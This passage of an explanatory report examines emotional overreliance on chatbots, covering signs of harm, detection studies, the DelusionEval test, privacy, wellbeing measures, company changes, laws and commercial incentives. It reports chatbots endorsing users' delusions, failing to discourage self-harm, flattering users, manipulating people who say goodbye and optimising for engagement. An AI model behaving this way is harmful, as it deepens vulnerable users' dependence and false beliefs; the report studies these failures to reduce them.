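| Failed attempts to cut down | She deletes the app and reinstalls it two days later | She needed it for a report | Partly, from her account |
| Distress when it is unavailable | An outage ruins her evening | She had a deadline | Only if she mentions it |
| Rising certainty | "Maybe she's busy" becomes "she never cared" | Her friend said something unkind | Yes, from her chats |
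| Wanting that outlasts enjoyment | She finds the chats dull but comes back every night | The chats are dull but useful | Only by asking her |

Distress when the chatbot is unavailable is one of the best-supported signs of harm, because in the Guangzhou survey, among people who used chatbots equally often, those who were more dependent tended to be lonelier. Using a chatbot mainly for companionship is weaker evidence by itself, because the Character.AI and Guangzhou surveys had opposite results. Still wanting to use the chatbot after enjoyment fades was too common in Kirk and colleagues' trial to identify a rare problem. Researchers have not yet followed a large group of users to see which combination of signs best predicts later harm.

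Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, describe how users experience some of these signs. Over six months, they interviewed 18 US adults who used general chatbots for emotional support at least once a week, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. Their chatbot sessions lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. One man, who had built a romantic companion in ChatGPT, noticed "a little bit of withdrawal" when he cut back and considered it an addiction. Another user said that the chatbot's constant questions had made her spiral, and that talking to a human therapist then resolved the problem.

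But the participants also valued the chatbots, and many had few alternatives. Some had stopped therapy because of its cost, and one couldn't afford even a discounted online service. Vecchione and colleagues conclude that what looks like overreliance may reflect the failure of other support. The study is too small, and its participants too self-selected, to show how common this is. Still, it is a good reason to ask, in addition to checking for the six signs, what the person would be doing without the chatbot. A lonely man who talks to a chatbot for three hours because he can't afford therapy may have the same usage record as one who has stopped answering his friends' calls.

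### Detecting overreliance in conversations

A language model can look for some of these signs in chat logs. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, November 2026) separates the ways people rely on a companion chatbot from the harm that may result. It lists 14 behaviours, such as depending on the chatbot for comfort, and 35 kinds of harm. After the researchers removed histories that consisted only of role-play, trained coders looked for these behaviours and harms in 114 chat histories that 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated.

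At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the chat histories, but signs of harm appeared in only 12 (10.5%). Even if all 12 also contained one of the behaviours, five in six of the people who showed such behaviour would have come to no visible harm. The two most common behaviours, treating the chatbot as a genuine companion and sharing details of one's private life, are not very alarming. Five chat histories contained 61% of all the messages showing any of the behaviours, a very uneven spread like that of the signs of emotional use among ChatGPT's heavy voice users.

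The researchers defined harm broadly, including anger and sadness that arose in the conversation. They counted, for example, one man's distress when he wrote that his wife was cheating on him and Replika replied by asking his name. But they could only count harm that people wrote about, so they would miss someone who lost a friend and never mentioned it.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could find the behaviours. They scored each detector with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged messages that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the detector finds):

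F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Twelve of the 14 behaviours had at least one detector that met the researchers' standard, which included an F1 score of at least 0.70 (a perfect detector scores 1).

| What the user does | Occurrences in the data | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the chatbot as a genuine companion | 457 | 0.70 |
| Depends on it for comfort | 178 | 0.78 |
| Lets it settle emotional questions | 87 | 0.93 |
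| Says that it alone can meet their needs | 16 | 0.96 |
| Says they don't need to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
| Returns compulsively | 1 | 0 |

The detectors missed every example of the last two behaviours, which are similar to shrinking human contact and failed attempts to cut down, two of the most useful signs. There were too few examples to show much about what language models can do in principle. But Nguyen and colleagues also think such behaviours are hard to see in text alone, and recommend combining conversations with usage records and people's own reports. Message counts may therefore be most useful for the signs that text detectors miss.

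The high scores would also fall sharply in real use. In the tests, one message in five contained the behaviour, but only 16 of the 12,726 user messages in the data claimed that the chatbot alone could meet the person's needs. If the best detector for this claim had equal precision and recall, it wrongly flagged about 1% of the test messages without the claim. On the full data, it would then find about 15 of the 16 real cases and raise around 137 false alarms. The number of false alarms could be several times lower, because the researchers deliberately included difficult messages in the tests, but most of the flags would probably still be wrong. The researchers caution against treating their scores as estimates of precision in ordinary use.

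### Testing the chatbot instead of the user

Another approach is to check whether a chatbot would make things worse for a vulnerable person. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, released such a test in August. It uses 589 excerpts from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots:

1. A model receives a real conversation up to one of the user's messages.
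2. It writes the next reply.
3. A second model, GPT-5.1, scores the reply from 0 to 10 for a behaviour such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.
4. The test moves on to the user's next message, always continuing from the original conversation and not from the new reply.

The scoring method agreed with human judgments 77.9% of the time. Its kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.566, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The method is adequate for comparing models over thousands of replies, but too unreliable for judging a single reply.

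| Who wrote the reply | Delusional | Relational, such as expressing romantic interest | Facilitates harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot in the original conversation | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | Under 1% |
| Grok 4.20 (without reasoning) | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |

The original replies score badly partly because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies but did much better when it answered the same messages again, so its second score is the fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 still did much better than that baseline. However, newer, larger models were not always better, and every model showed some of the behaviours.

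Longer conversations made several behaviours more common. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in reply to suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. OpenAI had reported in October 2025 that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Both results can be true because OpenAI tested responses to requests for instructions, and a chatbot can refuse to give instructions without discouraging the person from acting.

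A company can run a test like this before a release without monitoring its current users. But DelusionEval can't show whether a better score leads to fewer delusions, since no user reads the new replies.

### The privacy cost

A system has to monitor someone's most intimate conversations for weeks or months to detect growing reliance. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this could become a form of surveillance, and that a company could use the results to increase engagement. A list of users who say that only the chatbot understands them would be as useful to a team selling premium companions as to a safety team.

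The conversations also have less legal protection than many users expect. Vecchione and colleagues found that people had told chatbots about diagnoses, trauma and debts, often because the chats felt private. In the United States, the confidentiality rules for therapists don't cover these chats, and courts can order companies to hand them over. If a company labelled Helen as emotionally dependent, the label might be as sensitive as anything she had written.

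Researchers had to limit their studies to protect privacy. Nguyen and colleagues used only models they could run on their own machines. Moore and colleagues kept their main excerpts to about 20 messages because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones, and they did not release the longer conversations. Other researchers can therefore repeat the short test but not the long one, where the replies were often worse.

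A detector that ran on Helen's phone and showed the result only to her would avoid most of these problems. The company would not learn how many of its users were in trouble, but it could get that number from a survey.

### What to measure instead of engagement

Anderson and colleagues propose that companies ask willing users how they are doing days or weeks after a conversation. Such follow-ups could cover wellbeing, regret and progress towards goals:

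| Measure | What a company might ask Helen | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed wellbeing survey | A loneliness questionnaire after eight weeks | Measures how her life is going | Her move affects it too, and unhappy users may not answer |
| Later regret | "Do you wish you had handled that quarrel differently?" | Catches advice that felt good but turned out badly | People who still hold a false belief don't regret it |
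| Goals met | "You wanted to make two friends here. Have you?" | Judges the chatbot by her own standard | The chatbot can influence which goals she sets |

To learn what the chatbot itself caused, a company could send the same questions to the randomly chosen groups that already receive different versions.

Large companies have enough users to detect even rare harms this way. If one version doubled the share of people with serious emotional dependence from 0.15% to 0.30%, a test would need answers from about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one person in ten replied, the company would need to ask 160,000 people per group, a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's users. Detecting a 10% increase, from 0.15% to 0.165%, would take about 1.1 million answers per group, which is much harder but perhaps not impossible.

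Training a chatbot on these measures is harder than evaluating it with them. If Helen is lonelier after 12 weeks, the company can't easily tell which of several thousand replies contributed. Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking whether a love interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" may be a good answer once, but repeating it for weeks can delay an honest assessment, and ratings of single replies won't reflect that delay.

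They suggest three possible training signals, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping a user see the other person's point of view. The second is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to compare whole conversations by their results and prefer those that people later regret less.

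Any of these measures could fail the same way as thumbs-up ratings if a company optimised for it too strongly. A chatbot trained to raise survey scores might learn to make people feel cheerful on the day of the survey, or to steer them towards goals they were going to meet anyway. It would be safer to start by using the surveys as a check on new versions. A company could still compare versions by return rate, for example, but refuse to release one that made users lonelier.

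Anderson and colleagues also want companies to offer at least one optional mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing. The user would choose a role for the chatbot: a concierge that does what it is told, a collaborator that thinks things through with the user, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain its objections, and the user could overrule it. Companies would have to disclose what each mode optimises for. The proposal is plausible but untested. The benefits found in the Therabot trial may not carry over, because a general wellbeing mode would mostly serve people without clinical symptoms.

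### What companies have changed

OpenAI has made emotional reliance part of its standard safety tests for new models. The tests check, for instance, whether ChatGPT encourages real-world relationships when a user says they prefer it to people. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations, OpenAI scored the October 2025 version of GPT-5 at 97%, compared with 50% for the August version. Clinicians judged that the October version gave 42% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o. OpenAI estimates that replies falling short of its guidelines on reliance became about 80% less common in everyday use.

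These improvements are large, but OpenAI wrote the standards and designed the tests used to measure them. When two clinicians rated the same reply, they agreed only 71 to 77% of the time on whether it was desirable. The results describe what ChatGPT writes and don't show whether anyone became less dependent on it. In OpenAI's published example of a good reply, ChatGPT tells a user that they deserve connection with other people too, then asks why talking to ChatGPT feels easier. The question is sensible, but it also invites the user to keep talking to ChatGPT.

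OpenAI did not report in its October account how many people stop chatting when ChatGPT reminds them to take a break. The reminders may have only a small effect, because they are weaker than limits people set for themselves, and even those limits reduced app use by only 16% in Allcott and colleagues' experiment. Vecchione and colleagues' participants wanted something simpler, a chatbot that lets a conversation end. One had told the chatbot to stop asking questions because the conversation was over, but it replied again to say it wouldn't bother her.

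Other changes address more acute danger. In February 2026, OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify if the user seemed to need support. ChatGPT also uses "safety summaries" to recognise risks that become clear only over time, although OpenAI says this work covers only self-harm and harm to others. Neither change would do much for someone who is slowly losing touch with friends.

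On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the guidance around five values. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A chatbot that followed this value would help Helen work out what to say to her friend instead of writing every message for her.

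The practical effect may be small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the Spec also includes a commitment to optimise replies for users' benefit, not revenue. But the Spec mainly describes how models should behave, so a team could follow it and still have a target for daily users, like the one OpenAI set in October 2025.

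### What the laws require

New York and California passed two of the first laws on companion chatbots. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours while it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

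California's Senate Bill 243 took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell people they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled, and to publish their procedure for handling suicidal thoughts. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

Neither law limits companies' use of engagement as a target. An early draft of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. The reminders would also miss most people in the studies. Even the heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial would rarely, if ever, have triggered a three-hour reminder. Allan Brooks would have received about four a day, but he already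 knew he was talking to a chatbot when he mistakenly believed what it told him about mathematics.

It is too early to know whether the laws work. California companies don't have to file their first annual reports until July 2027, and these will include the number of times a chatbot referred someone to a crisis service. A rise in that number could mean that more people were in danger or that chatbots had become better at detecting it. Moore and colleagues note that 42 US states have also demanded that AI companies guard against sycophancy and "delusional outputs". But a legal limit on sycophancy would need a test that courts could trust more than a score that matches human judgment 78% of the time.

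### Is it paternalistic to discourage heavy use?

Adults are free to spend their evenings on things others consider bad for them. The people who decide how much reliance on a chatbot is too much will probably have more friends and better access to therapy than many of the people affected. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that calling a behaviour overreliance can impose assumptions about how people ought to seek comfort. They worry most about people who have few other sources of company.

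Interventions can also do harm. The man with the romantic companion told Vecchione and colleagues that OpenAI's changes had "lobotomized" her, and that the version he recreated elsewhere was like a copy of a copy. In the illustrative example, a company that restricted its heaviest 1% of users would impose a similar loss on 9,250 other people to reach the 750 it meant to help. Even those 750 might be worse off if they had nobody else to talk to.

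Anderson and colleagues reply that their wellbeing mode would be optional, reversible and open about its aims. They also point out that a chatbot trained for approval already influences people without telling them, so the status quo isn't neutral. The 2020 experiment with app limits showed that many people want help with self-control. Giving them a candid chatbot respects their choice better than giving them a flattering one and assuming they like it.

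This reply works well for people like Helen, who might turn on a coach mode on a Sunday afternoon because she knows how she behaves at midnight. But it doesn't help people who would never choose the mode. In the experiment on flattery, more than half of the people who tried three chatbots preferred to continue with the sycophantic one. Someone who believes they have made a historic discovery is also unlikely to ask for a sceptical coach. Some of Vecchione and colleagues' participants had already told their chatbots not to flatter them. The researchers observe that people find it hardest to keep correcting a chatbot when they are distressed, which is when the correction matters most.

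For people who won't choose a safer mode, the choice of intervention should depend on how much it would burden someone who didn't need it. Not confirming a delusion has almost no effect on other users, so it should be the default for everyone. A question such as "have you talked to your friend about this?" is a minor annoyance at worst, and a company could justify it on weak evidence. Cutting off access or alerting a relative is much more serious. Nguyen and colleagues argue that more intrusive responses should require stronger evidence, and that automated detection alone should never justify a drastic one. Because current detectors are so unreliable, that standard rules out most interventions stronger than a gentle question.

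### The commercial cost of a less validating chatbot

Some users found OpenAI's GPT-5 cold, which suggests that making a chatbot less flattering can put users off. A company that makes its chatbot more candid also risks losing users to a more flattering competitor, in which case it loses business without protecting anyone.

But some safeguards seem to have little effect on how much users like the replies. In OpenAI's internal tests, users of everyday chats showed no meaningful preference between replies written with and without safety summaries. Validation and manipulation can also put users off. Several participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study disliked validation they called "glazing", and one began to avoid companion apps after learning how they manipulate users who say goodbye. Companies can also be sued over harm. OpenAI reports that a California court has combined several mental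 health cases about ChatGPT into one proceeding, and that lawyers plan to file more.

The size of the cost depends partly on how a company charges. If Helen pays a fixed monthly subscription and keeps renewing, the company makes more money from her when she chats for 12 minutes a day than when she chats for 48, because she costs less to serve. If it earns money from advertising or charges by the message, it makes more when she chats longer. A company that depends on subscriptions can therefore care less about minutes than about whether people still think the product is worth paying for, although a dependent user will also renew.

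Rules that apply to every company would reduce each company's fear of losing users to a more flattering rival. For example, if all large chatbot companies had to publish results from the same wellbeing survey, users and journalists could compare products on wellbeing as well as popularity. Companies would not have to make their chatbots colder, and those whose users were doing well would have a reason to advertise it.
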